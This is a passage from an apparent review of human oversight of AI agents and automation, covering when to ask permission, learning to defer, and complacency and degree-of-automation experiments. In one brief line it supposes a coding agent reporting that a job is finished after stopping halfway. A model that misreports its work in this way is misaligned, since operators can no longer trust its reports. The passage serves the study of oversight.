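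A low d does not make the action any safer. If the agent proceeds, the expected loss is 2 minutes whether or not the operator is paying attention. The inequality compares asking only with proceeding, and there are other options. Suppose the action saves the operator 1.5 minutes when it goes well, and the agent corrects any error that the operator catches. The net value of each option, in minutes, is then:

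| | d = 0.9 | d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed without asking | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ask first | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Leave the action undone | 0 | 0 |

With the inattentive operator, the agent should not take the action unless it has another safeguard. An automatic test that takes 0.1 minutes and catches 60% of errors would raise the value of proceeding to +0.6. A designer could also reduce L, for example by capping payments or delaying them so that someone can cancel. Another option is to raise d by showing the operator exactly what will change.

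An action can be unsafe even when asking about it is worth the effort. If L were 10,000 minutes, asking the inattentive operator would save an expected 60 minutes for one minute of effort, but the expected loss from missed errors would still be 140 minutes.

The formula also leaves out sound actions that the operator rejects. If this happens to 5% of sound actions and loses 20 minutes each time, it adds an average of 0.98 minutes to each request. Even at d = 0.9, asking then loses more time (1.98 minutes) than it saves (1.8 minutes).

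The estimate of e is another weak point because it often has to come from the agent. An agent that estimates its error rate at 0.5% when it is 2% would put the benefit of asking the careful operator at 0.45 minutes and would not ask. Overconfident agents therefore ask too rarely, and the operator gets no request that would alert them to a possible error.

### Questions that go unanswered

An agent may also have to decide what to do when nobody replies. In 2002 Paul Scerri and colleagues addressed this with transfer-of-control strategies, which are plans made in advance for how a decision should move between an agent and people. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes these transfers as revisable and as accounting for uncertain response times and the effect on the team. An agent can thus take back a decision it has passed to a person if no answer comes.

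A simple model shows how long the agent should wait. Suppose that the operator's answer would save 20 minutes compared with the agent's own decision, and that each minute of waiting delays work by 0.4 minutes. If h is the chance of an answer in the next minute, the agent should wait as long as 20h exceeds 0.4. If h never changed, the agent should either decide at once or wait indefinitely. In practice, h falls because the longer the operator is silent, the more likely it is that they are away.

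Suppose there is an even chance that the operator is at their desk when the question arrives. If they are, they answer at a rate of 0.2 per minute, so an answer takes five minutes on average. After t minutes of silence, the rate at which an answer arrives is h = 0.2/(1 + e^(0.2t)), where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The agent should stop waiting after about 11 minutes. If the delay holds up four people instead of one, the loss per minute is 1.6 and the agent should stop after about 2 minutes.

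After that, the agent can pass the question to a colleague or postpone the work instead of carrying out its preferred action. If the action is irreversible, treating silence as approval would bring back the problem of the inattentive operator, with d at zero.

### Learning which cases to pass on

Some systems learn their deferral rule from past cases. For example, a program that reads scans might learn which ones to send to a radiologist. David Madras and colleagues in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag in 2020, developed this approach, known as learning to defer. In the standard objective, each case incurs the loss

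(1 − r) × (model's loss) + r × (person's loss + cost of their time)

where r is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. Training looks for the deferral rule, and often the model as well, that makes the average loss as small as possible.

The formula includes the person's loss because a model's uncertainty about a case does not mean that a person would do better. Suppose half the scans are type A and half are type B. On type A, the model errs 10% of the time and the radiologist 2%. On type B, the model errs 20% of the time and the radiologist 25%.

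| Rule | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| Model reads everything | 15% |
| Defer type B, where the model is less reliable | 17.5% |
| Defer type A, where the radiologist helps more | 11% |

A system that deferred based only on its own errors would defer type B cases and do worse than one that never deferred. Training the model together with the deferral rule can improve performance further, because training can focus on the cases the model will keep.

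To learn such a rule, the system needs records of people's decisions on cases where the right answer is known. It also needs people to keep making the same errors once the system is in use. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, note that methods of this kind take the person's way of deciding as given. But deferral changes the person's work. A radiologist who used to see a mixture of scans may now see mostly difficult ones, or so many that they have to hurry, and the recorded error rates may no longer apply.

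### Several agents sharing one person

Each question also delays the answers to other questions. Wang and colleagues study this with a model in which several agents work for one person and each lacks a piece of information. A purchasing agent, for example, may not know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. In each period, an agent can search old records for the answer, do work that does not depend on it, or submit a question and keep working while the question is pending. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns penalties to searches, questions, answers and delays, and a central controller tries to keep the total low.

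In the single-agent case, an agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner than one with none, because it can work while it waits for a reply, whereas searching for the answer would take time away from that work. Asking early can also be worthwhile if the agent can withdraw the question after finding the answer itself. Wang and colleagues conclude that a low number of questions is a poor indicator of a well-designed agent.

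Wang and colleagues prove that when several agents have questions for a person, no score based on each question's urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer itself always puts the questions in the optimal order. In their example, agent A has the most urgent task and a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records. Agent B has a less urgent task and a 10% chance of finding its answer. Agent C has the least urgent task, and only the person can answer its question.

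| Agents waiting | Expected cost if the person answers A first | Expected cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A. Once C joins, answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. The person should then answer B while A searches, since A will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. A score computed only from each agent's own state cannot produce both orders, because the states of A and B are the same in both cases. The product of expectancy and value in SEEV and Carbonell's risk are both scores of this kind. They were designed for monitoring and could put questions in the wrong order.

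Finding the optimal plan becomes impractical quickly as tasks are added. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy instead solves small problems exactly and combines the results. For every pair of tasks, it calculates how much larger the total penalty is when they share a person than when each has its own. Suppose two agents can do nothing more until the person answers their questions, and the person is available half the time. The agent that goes second waits two extra periods on average. If each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other, the less urgent task should go second, and sharing adds 2. The policy estimates future penalties by adding these pairwise increases to the penalties for the separate tasks, and then picks the plan with the lowest expected total.

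Over 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum and at worst 1.87% above it. On average, the policy reduced cost by 18.2% compared with always asking the most urgent question, 30.6% compared with asking in random order, and 28.7% compared with having each agent search once and then ask. A version that ignored the pairwise costs was only 1.24% above the optimum, so with few tasks most of the saving comes from balancing search and questions for each agent. Coordination matters more as the number of tasks grows. With 48 tasks, accounting for the pairwise costs reduced cost by 12.1%.

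The policy requires estimates of how often the person is available and how likely each search is to succeed. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong estimates, its average gap rose to at most 0.74%, but one set of tasks cost 10.26% more than the optimum because the estimate of the person's availability was too low.

All these results assume that every human answer and every successful search is correct. In a further test with language-model agents choosing suppliers, the "person" was a script that always returned the right answer. The assumption is plausible when agents ask about a preference, since a manager usually knows what delivery time is acceptable, but much less plausible when they ask for permission. In terms of the asking threshold, Wang and colleagues set d at 1, and a policy tuned on that basis would send questions to a tired operator as if every answer were correct. They also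 leave out the option of acting on a guess and repairing the result later.

### Spending a fixed budget of checks

Some organisations start from the number of human checks they can afford. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) considers a company that uses AI to predict, for example, how customers would answer a set of survey questions. The company can correct the AI's average for each question by collecting some real answers, and must decide how many to buy for each.

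If the company knew how much uncertainty the AI left on each question, the best number of human answers would be proportional to

√(importance × remaining variance / cost per answer)

The square root appears for much the same reason as in the formula for the interval between checks. In a real survey of 68 questions, the remaining variance ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. If the questions are equally important and cost the same, the hardest should therefore get about three times as many human answers as the easiest.

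The company does not know these variances in advance, so Ye and colleagues' method estimates them as the answers come in. It selects the question for which another answer might reduce the error most for its cost, using more optimistic estimates for questions with little data. To match the accuracy of an equal division, it needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers in simulations but only up to 4.5% fewer in the real survey. The gain is largest when questions differ greatly in difficulty, importance or cost.

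The company can tolerate noisy human answers in this setting because it averages many of them, but it must draw them from the same population as the AI's predictions. Approving an agent's action, however, usually involves one decision, so there is nothing to average. The method could help a manager decide which agents' past work to sample when estimating their error rates, but it would not stop a particular wrong payment.

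### When the AI does better alone

Under strong assumptions, one can also calculate whether a person should be involved in a decision at all. Amin and colleagues model a person who estimates an unknown quantity and also sees an AI's estimate. The person and the AI may rely partly on the same evidence, as when a doctor and an AI both use the same blood test. A person who treats the AI's estimate as independent then counts the shared evidence twice.

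The model measures information by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. Let b be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h that of the person's own information and a that of the AI's. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The expected squared error is 1/(b + h) for the person alone and 1/(b + a) for the AI alone. For a person who uses the AI but double-counts, it is

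1/T + 2λa/T², where T = b + h + a

Amin and colleagues derive the level of AI precision above which the AI alone does better than this person. Their condition rearranges to

2λa(b + a) > h(b + h + a)

With b = h = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is a = √2, or about 1.41. The expected errors on either side of it are:

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person who double-counts | Person who uses the AI optimally |
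|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.429 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.385 |

At a precision of 1.5, the AI does slightly better alone than with the person who double-counts, but a person who allowed for the overlap would still do better with the AI than the AI does alone. More overlap makes assistance less useful. Above λ = 0.5, a weak AI makes the person who double-counts perform worse than they would alone. In this example, once λ exceeds 0.75, the best arrangement is always the person alone or the AI alone.

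Amin and colleagues describe automation as inevitable if AI keeps improving and people go on using it in the same way. The second condition matters because, in their model, leaving people out would never be best if they used the AI optimally. Better training or a display that separates new evidence from shared evidence would therefore raise the threshold. The model also assumes normally distributed information and a penalty that grows with the square of the error, so its formula for the threshold does not apply to a yes-or-no choice where one kind of error is much worse than the other, such as whether an agent may delete a database.

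## Laboratory experiments on checking automation too little or too much

The rules for permission requests depend on how likely an operator is to catch an error, and the examples so far have assumed this probability. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tried to measure it by making automation fail while the people using it are busy with other work. Most of these experiments count the failures that people detect. A few also record what people check, which helps distinguish operators who did not look from those who looked but missed the fault.

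### The 1993 complacency experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people do a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level. An automated routine monitored the aircraft's gauges for malfunctions, and participants had to catch any that it missed.

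Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe the same kind of experiment in more detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. There were 24 participants, and each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, in which a pointer on one of four gauges shifted away from the middle. Normally a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks, but warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

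For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. The automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every block for half of this group, and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For the remaining participants, reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Both groups had an average of 4.5 failures to catch per block, so they differed only in whether reliability changed over time.

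Parasuraman and colleagues expected people to monitor automation less well when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a mindset that forms when someone first encounters a device and hardens if the device keeps behaving in the same way. As predicted, participants with variable reliability were catching more than 80% of the failures after the fourth block, while the detection rate of those with constant reliability stayed low. The two groups had performed equally well in manual practice. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

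In the 1993 paper, the gap in failure detection between constant and variable reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. There was no gap when monitoring was the only task, and participants detected failures very efficiently. They were evidently able to monitor the automation, and did it badly only when the tracking and fuel tasks competed for their attention. One possible remedy is to return the automated task to the operator for a while.

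### Whether the participants looked too seldom

As Moray and Inagaki argued, a missed failure does not prove that someone looked less often than they should have. Suppose a participant looks at all four gauges at regular intervals, and each look reveals any current failure. If each failure lasts ten seconds, looking every 30 seconds catches a third of them. Looking every 12.5 seconds catches 80% but takes 168 more looks an hour.

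| | Automation 87.5% reliable | Automation 56.25% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per hour | 12 | 42 |
| Caught by looking every 30 seconds | 4 | 14 |
| Caught by looking every 12.5 seconds | 9.6 | 33.6 |
| Extra looks per extra failure caught | 30 | 8.6 |

On these figures, a participant who weighed effort against results would have looked more often at the less reliable automation. But in the 1992 data, detection did not differ significantly between the two constant reliability levels, which surprised Parasuraman and colleagues. Each level had only a few participants, so the study could have missed a real difference.

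Missing a fault had little consequence for participants because the fault soon cleared. They could reasonably have decided to check the gauges less and put the effort into tracking and fuel management, as the instructions encouraged. If they had, the constant-reliability group should have done better than the other group at those two tasks, but it did not do significantly better. This favours the view that the group checked the gauges too little and gained nothing from it. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because fuel management varied so much between people in a companion experiment in the same report that an apparent benefit of automation was not statistically significant.

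### A single failure in half an hour

The automation in these experiments failed at least twice every ten minutes, far more often than would be acceptable in real equipment. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore had the automation fail only once in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). One group did a tracking task, managed fuel and monitored the engine, while a second only monitored the engine. A third group watched for a rare signal in a simple visual vigilance task.

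Participants who did all three tasks were worse at catching the automation's failure than at catching engine malfunctions when monitoring without automation. More of them caught the failure in the first ten minutes of the 30-minute session than in the last ten. Performance on the simple vigilance task declined similarly, but participants who monitored only the engine did equally well early and late in the session.

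People can therefore monitor automation poorly even when it rarely fails. The comparison also suggests that time on watch does not fully explain poor monitoring, since the engine-only group watched for just as long. Perhaps the engine display was varied enough to hold people's attention, while the simple task was dull and the full simulation gave them too many other things to do. However, Molloy and Parasuraman had only one failure per session, and a single hit or miss is a coarse measure of how any one person monitors.

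### Differences between people

Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes a 2001 experiment by Prinzel and colleagues. They gave 40 students a 20-item questionnaire about their attitudes to automation, including whether cash machines save time compared with bank tellers. The students then did two 40-minute sessions of tracking, fuel management and supervising automation. Those who scored above the median for complacency did worse at monitoring.

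These students also did worse at tracking, which they performed by hand. If the questionnaire measured only misplaced faith in automation, one would expect them to neglect the automated task but do at least as well at the others. The students' questionnaire scores also correlated at 0.71 with their scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, so the two share about half their variance. The scale may therefore partly identify people who are absent-minded in general. An employer who used it to select supervisors for AI agents could not be sure whether it was screening for misplaced faith in automation or for general absent-mindedness.

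### Measuring the checks themselves

Simulations of process control, the running of industrial plants, allow a more direct measure of checking. If the display hides each reading until the operator opens it, the computer can log every check. Researchers can then identify the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis and calculate what share of them the operator opened. For example, if a decision aid reports a leaking oxygen valve and confirming the leak takes three readings, an operator who opens one of them has done a third of the necessary checking.

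Unlike a rate of looking, this standard applies to one diagnosis at a time, and it works even when the automation is right. An operator who accepts ten correct diagnoses without opening any readings makes no errors, but the log still shows no checks. Poor checking often has no consequences. If a false diagnosis conflicts with only one of the three readings, an operator who opens one at random misses the conflict two times out of three, but this can happen only when the aid is wrong, which is rare.

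Operators using decision aids can make omission errors, where they fail to act because the aid raised no alarm, and commission errors, where they act on a false recommendation. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experience of failures protects against both. Their 24 participants worked with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. In training, some participants experienced faults for which the aid gave no alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur.

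Participants who had experienced missed alarms were less complacent about alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors. They were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses, however, and made no fewer commission errors, so what they learned from one kind of failure did not extend to the aid's other function. Training to prevent both kinds of error would presumably have to include both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses. By the same reasoning, a programmer who has seen a coding agent stop halfway through a job may still believe the agent when it reports that it has finished.

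The number of failures and the time between them also matter. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. The failures affected people more than the periods when the aid worked well did.

It is reasonable, to some extent, for an operator's estimate of the failure rate to rise quickly after a failure and fall slowly without one. Suppose an operator initially expects one failure in 40 hours and gives that expectation the same weight as 40 hours of experience. After 100 hours without a failure, the estimate should fall to one in 140 hours. A single failure then doubles it to one in 70, and it takes another 140 trouble-free hours to bring it back down. But the best checking frequency is proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so a doubled rate justifies checking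 only about 1.4 times as often. An operator who reacts by checking ten times as often may have been checking too little before the failure and is now checking too much.

### Looking without seeing

People can open a reading, or look straight at it, without taking it in. Psychologists call the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is elsewhere inattentional blindness. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) summarises the evidence from people before turning to machines. In the best-known medical case, radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and 83% failed to report a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted, although many of them had looked directly at it.

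Shin also cites a study in which eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had a melanoma. Unlike the gorilla, these signs were relevant to a diagnosis. In both cases the task had narrowed what the viewer treated as relevant. Expertise does not reliably prevent this, and may make it worse by sharpening the viewer's idea of what to look for.

Automation can make it easier for people's minds to wander. In a radar simulation, participants either steered an aircraft around obstacles or monitored automation that did so. Their minds wandered more when the automation was steering, and wandered more the longer they worked. Workload did not explain the difference between steering and monitoring. An eye tracker could record someone whose mind is wandering as looking at the right part of the screen.

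A warning triggered by gaze cannot help when an operator looks at a faulty reading but doesn't recognise the fault. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, accept eye tracking as a useful way to evaluate how airline pilots monitor their instruments, but warn against relying on it alone. Suppose an operator looks at the faulty reading in 80% of failures and recognises the fault in half of those cases. The operator then detects 40% of failures unaided. A trigger that sounds a warning whenever the operator has not looked could add at most the 20% in which the operator never looked. In the remaining 40%, the operator looked but missed the fault, and the trigger stays silent because it treats the look as a successful check.

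Not looking at a display is better evidence that an operator missed a fault than looking is that they understood it. It is still not proof, because people also notice movement at the edge of their vision. A gaze trigger is therefore better suited to starting a reminder than to deciding that no reminder is needed. To decide that, a system needs some sign that the operator understands. It could ask them to enter the reading, for example, or to state what the agent is about to change, although each question takes time and interrupts other work.

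### False alarms and over-attending

An operator who has learned not to trust a system may check it constantly, or may stop responding to it. Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting on an alarm and "reliance" to mean leaving the system alone while it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed faults should reduce only reliance. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested this in 2007 with 32 students, who did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. Missed faults appeared to affect only reliance, as expected. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more than missed faults did.

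If false alarms also reduce reliance, the operator goes back to checking the raw data during quiet periods, when the automation is working properly. This takes attention away from the other task, and the operator loses much of the benefit of the alarm.

Alarms that miss enough faults can also have this effect. Researchers gave four groups alarm systems with reliabilities from 69% to 94%, all of which erred by missing faults, and had a fifth group monitor without alarms. Every group with alarms monitored better than the group without. But participants with the least reliable alarms did so by putting more effort into scanning the displays, and their performance on another task suffered. A count of detected faults alone would not have shown this. Whether they were over-attending depends on how much the extra detections were worth compared with the loss on the other task.

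These participants reacted to low reliability differently from those in the 1992 experiment, whose detection stayed poor even when the automation missed almost half the faults. The instructions could explain part of the difference, since Parasuraman and colleagues had told people to concentrate on the manual tasks. Unlike the 1992 experiment, the alarm study also included eye tracking, which can reveal extra effort that does not lead to extra detections.

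Outside the laboratory, operators can receive too many alarms to check each one. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a survey by the security company Vectra AI in which computer-security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. The teams could not deal with 67% of them and reported that 83% were false. At that rate, an analyst has to investigate about six alerts to find one real problem. It is then sensible to ignore a type of alert that has always proved harmless, but an analyst who does so can miss the first intrusion that triggers it.

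People may also decline to use automation. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which participants had to sort characters into letters and numbers while correcting a drifting marker. They could pass the sorting to automation that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% used it under normal conditions, and 50% when workload was high. Telling a letter from a number is so easy that many participants may have expected to do better themselves, so their reluctance may not have been distrust. The share who used the automation did not fall after it failed. In a later experiment, a third of the participating pilots kept using it throughout the failure, so reluctance to start using a system evidently does not ensure that people will stop when they should.

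### The 2010 review and later work

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a decision aid without properly weighing other evidence, and it leads to both omission and commission errors. They concluded that this bias affects teams as well as individuals and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They regarded complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both.

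Bahner and colleagues found that participants exposed to missed alarms during training made fewer omission errors, so the conclusion about training is too broad for those errors. The conclusion fits their result for commission errors, although their experiment used only one kind of failure in training.

More recent work extends these findings. In *When automation fails*, Stasch and Mack study the tension between concentrating on one task and switching readily to another. Earlier experiments on this tension used fully manual work, and Stasch and Mack add automation of varying reliability. This matters for supervision because an operator who protects the current task from interruption may be slow to notice a failure elsewhere.

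Shin tested whether AI models overlook things in a similar way to people. Four language models were given written radiology cases in which a life-threatening condition accompanied a lung nodule. When told to report all significant findings, they almost always mentioned the condition. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in only 8% to 53% of cases. The size of the effect varied greatly among the four models, and more capable models have since appeared. But an operator who asks an assistant a narrow question may get an answer that leaves out important things outside that question. In another 24 cases, a separate model given an open-ended instruction to look for omissions found every missing finding.

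Conklin and colleagues apply the 1993 result to AI oversight. They propose a system for submarine crews that would hold back low-value security alerts when the operator is busy. To prevent complacency, it would also require periodic reviews of cases the AI had handled alone, which they liken to variable reliability. They have not tested the system on operators. The comparison is loose because reviewing correct work does not expose the operator to failures, whereas the participants in 1993 met real failures in clusters.

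Copying the experiment more closely would mean making good automation worse half the time, so it would miss more malfunctions. The variable automation caught an average of 71.9% of malfunctions. If operators catch 80% of what it misses, the two together catch 94.4%. Automation with a constant reliability of 87.5% reaches the same total if operators catch only 55% of what it misses. Variable reliability would still have an advantage if the automation stopped completely, since detection would then depend entirely on the operator. Inserting known faults into a training exercise, or into a copy of the agent's work, could give operators similar experience without degrading the real service.

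### Short sessions, students and frequent failures

Researchers make automation fail often because rare failures produce very little data. Even the more reliable automation of 1992 left 12 failures an hour for the participant to catch. An agent that failed once in 40 hours would fail 480 times less often, and a participant would have to work 800 hours to encounter 20 failures. Giving each participant only one failure avoids this but requires more participants. A researcher needs about 39 per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a group that catches 80% of failures from one that catches 50%, at the usual significance level.

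Frequent failures in these experiments probably make people more watchful than they would be at work, since each failure they notice reminds them to keep checking. Low stakes make them less watchful, because a student who misses a pointer on a gauge loses nothing, while a pilot could lose the aircraft. The experiments don't show which effect is larger, so their detection rates can't be used to estimate how likely a manager is to spot a wrong payment.

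Experts have shown the same complacency as students, so the use of student participants casts less doubt on the basic finding than on estimates of its size. The size may differ for experienced operators, who may know which failures are likely and where they would show up. Half-hour sessions can show that monitoring deteriorates within 20 minutes, but not what happens over months, when operators might learn an agent's weaknesses or forget that it has any.

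The best way to measure checking also depends on how long a fault lasts. The malfunctions in the flight simulation cleared after ten seconds, so a participant who looked too late missed them. A coding agent's faulty edit usually stays in the file until someone finds it, so a late check can still limit the damage. For such work, how long errors remain and how much damage they do before they are found are more useful measures than the share that operators catch within a fixed period.

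## Experiments on how far to automate and what happens at failure

The complacency experiments varied how reliable the automation was or how much other work people had, but not how much of the task the automation did. Other experiments vary how much it does. The automation might point out a fault, recommend a repair or carry out the repair, and researchers compare how well people perform while it works and after it fails.

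### The lumberjack effect

In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. A higher degree of automation should improve performance and lower workload while the automation works. When it fails, the operator should cope worse than they would have with less automation. The proposed reason is that the operator loses situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening in the system. They may then not notice that something is wrong, or may notice without understanding the problem.

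The harm from a failure should increase most when a system goes from informing the operator to deciding for them. Suppose a hospital system lists a patient's abnormal results and suggests a diagnosis. The doctor still has to think through the patient's condition to choose a treatment. If the system also chooses the treatment, the doctor can approve it without thinking the condition through. People remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read, so this doctor may know less about the case if the system stops working.

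Sebok and Wickens (2017), in *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction*, add that decisions are harder to automate well than diagnoses. A diagnosis is right or wrong, but the choice of treatment depends on how bad an unnecessary operation is compared with an untreated illness. A doctor may accept a system's diagnosis but give these harms different weights from those built into the system. The doctor will then consider the recommendation a mistake, even though the system worked as designed.

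### Early experiments on operator control

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, to help with a navigation task. They varied how much control people kept, then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness tended to make slow decisions after the failure, and the level of control strongly affected how much awareness people lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from actively working out decisions to passively receiving them.

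If that is right, telling operators to watch more carefully will not fully solve the problem, because watching is also passive. But awareness and decision time were only correlated. People who put less effort into the task could have both known less and decided more slowly.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a flight experiment that is also relevant to the boundary between informing and acting. In one condition, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation, so the researchers recommended that pilots keep control of weapon release. This result concerns alertness while the automation is running, which is only part of what a pilot needs when it fails.

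### The 2014 meta-analysis

Individual experiments of this kind are usually small, and their results conflict. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey therefore combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment, giving manual work a 0 and ranking automation higher if it covered later stages or had more authority. The ranking was never ambiguous, because no experiment compared a system that covered later stages with one that had more authority.

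They also ranked the results. If two conditions differed significantly, the better one got the higher rank; otherwise they tied. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. For example, if an experiment compares three degrees of automation and performance improves significantly at each step, tau is 1. If performance improves significantly only at the highest degree, tau is 0.82.

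| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation works | 16 | +0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Performance after automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Performance on other tasks while automation works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Workload as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

All five averages point in the predicted direction, but they measure how consistently experiments favour one direction, not how large the differences are. A significant delay of one second counts as much as a significant delay of one minute, so a designer cannot use the −0.34 to estimate how much longer an operator would take to recover.

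The evidence is also much stronger for the benefits than for the costs. Onnasch and her colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. They had a reason to predict a direction, so their choice is defensible, but two-tailed tests, which count differences in either direction, would double the p-values and leave only the benefit to routine performance significant at the usual 5% level. The cost at failure rests on nine experiments, five of which showed it. Wickens calls the effect on situation awareness weak and points out that its correlation with failure performance does not prove that one causes the other.

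Some experiments contradict the pattern. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports that more automation went with better situation awareness (tau of 0.60) and, unexpectedly, with higher workload (0.80). More recent results on workload are still inconsistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies of partly automated cars found unsuitable levels of workload and others found levels similar to those in manual driving.

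The most influential result concerns the boundary between automation that informs and automation that decides. Six of the 18 experiments compared automation on either side of it. Their average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and Manzey and Onnasch had worked on both. The −0.90 is therefore weaker evidence for keeping people involved in decisions than its size suggests, though the boundary is plausible on other grounds.

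Onnasch and her colleagues found no sign that the trade-off depended on whether participants were students or experts. Only three of the experiments used experts, though, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference.

### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the trade-off among licensed operators in a simulator that reproduces an entire nuclear control room. Eight crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, once by hand and three times with a computerised procedure system that did progressively more of the work. In each scenario a valve failed to close.

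The crews handled the fault about equally well at every degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning measured better situation awareness as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction, and concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Jamieson and Skraaning had doubted the approach for some time. Their slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) list simulator studies of automation going back to 1997. In their reply to Kaber, they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges from interactions that nobody can predict from simple experiments. They prefer to study realistic work first and derive design principles from it.

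Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, answered with five criticisms:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system did not. Testing the lumberjack effect requires the automation itself to stop working or give wrong instructions.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators how important various plant readings were. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
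- The operators' own ratings did show a significant trend towards feeling out of the loop as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether a benefit in normal operation came with a cost at failure.

In their rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and again warned designers that evidence for the trade-off in complex work is lacking.

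### What survives of the dispute

The most serious problem for the claim that there is no trade-off is the small number of crews. With eight crews that each work under every condition, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two conditions only if the difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. If high automation delayed the average crew's response by 30 seconds, with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, an experiment of this size would detect the delay only about a quarter of the time. Jamieson and Skraaning's result therefore does not rule out a loss of performance that would matter in an emergency. A drone-routing experiment that they cited in support had only six participants.

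The criticism of the awareness measure also holds, because an experienced operator could rate the readings correctly from general knowledge of the plant. A higher score therefore does not show that automation helped the crew follow events. A better measure is hard to find because researchers have not agreed on a well-validated one for process control.

The objection about the valve is sound, but it applies only to failures of the procedure system itself. A procedure system that keeps working can help the crew deal with a broken valve, so one would not expect more automation to make the crew perform worse. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the procedure system gives a wrong instruction. But plant designers also need to know whether automation leaves crews less able to handle faulty equipment, which was one of Bainbridge's concerns, and the study found no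 sign of this for the fault that these crews faced.

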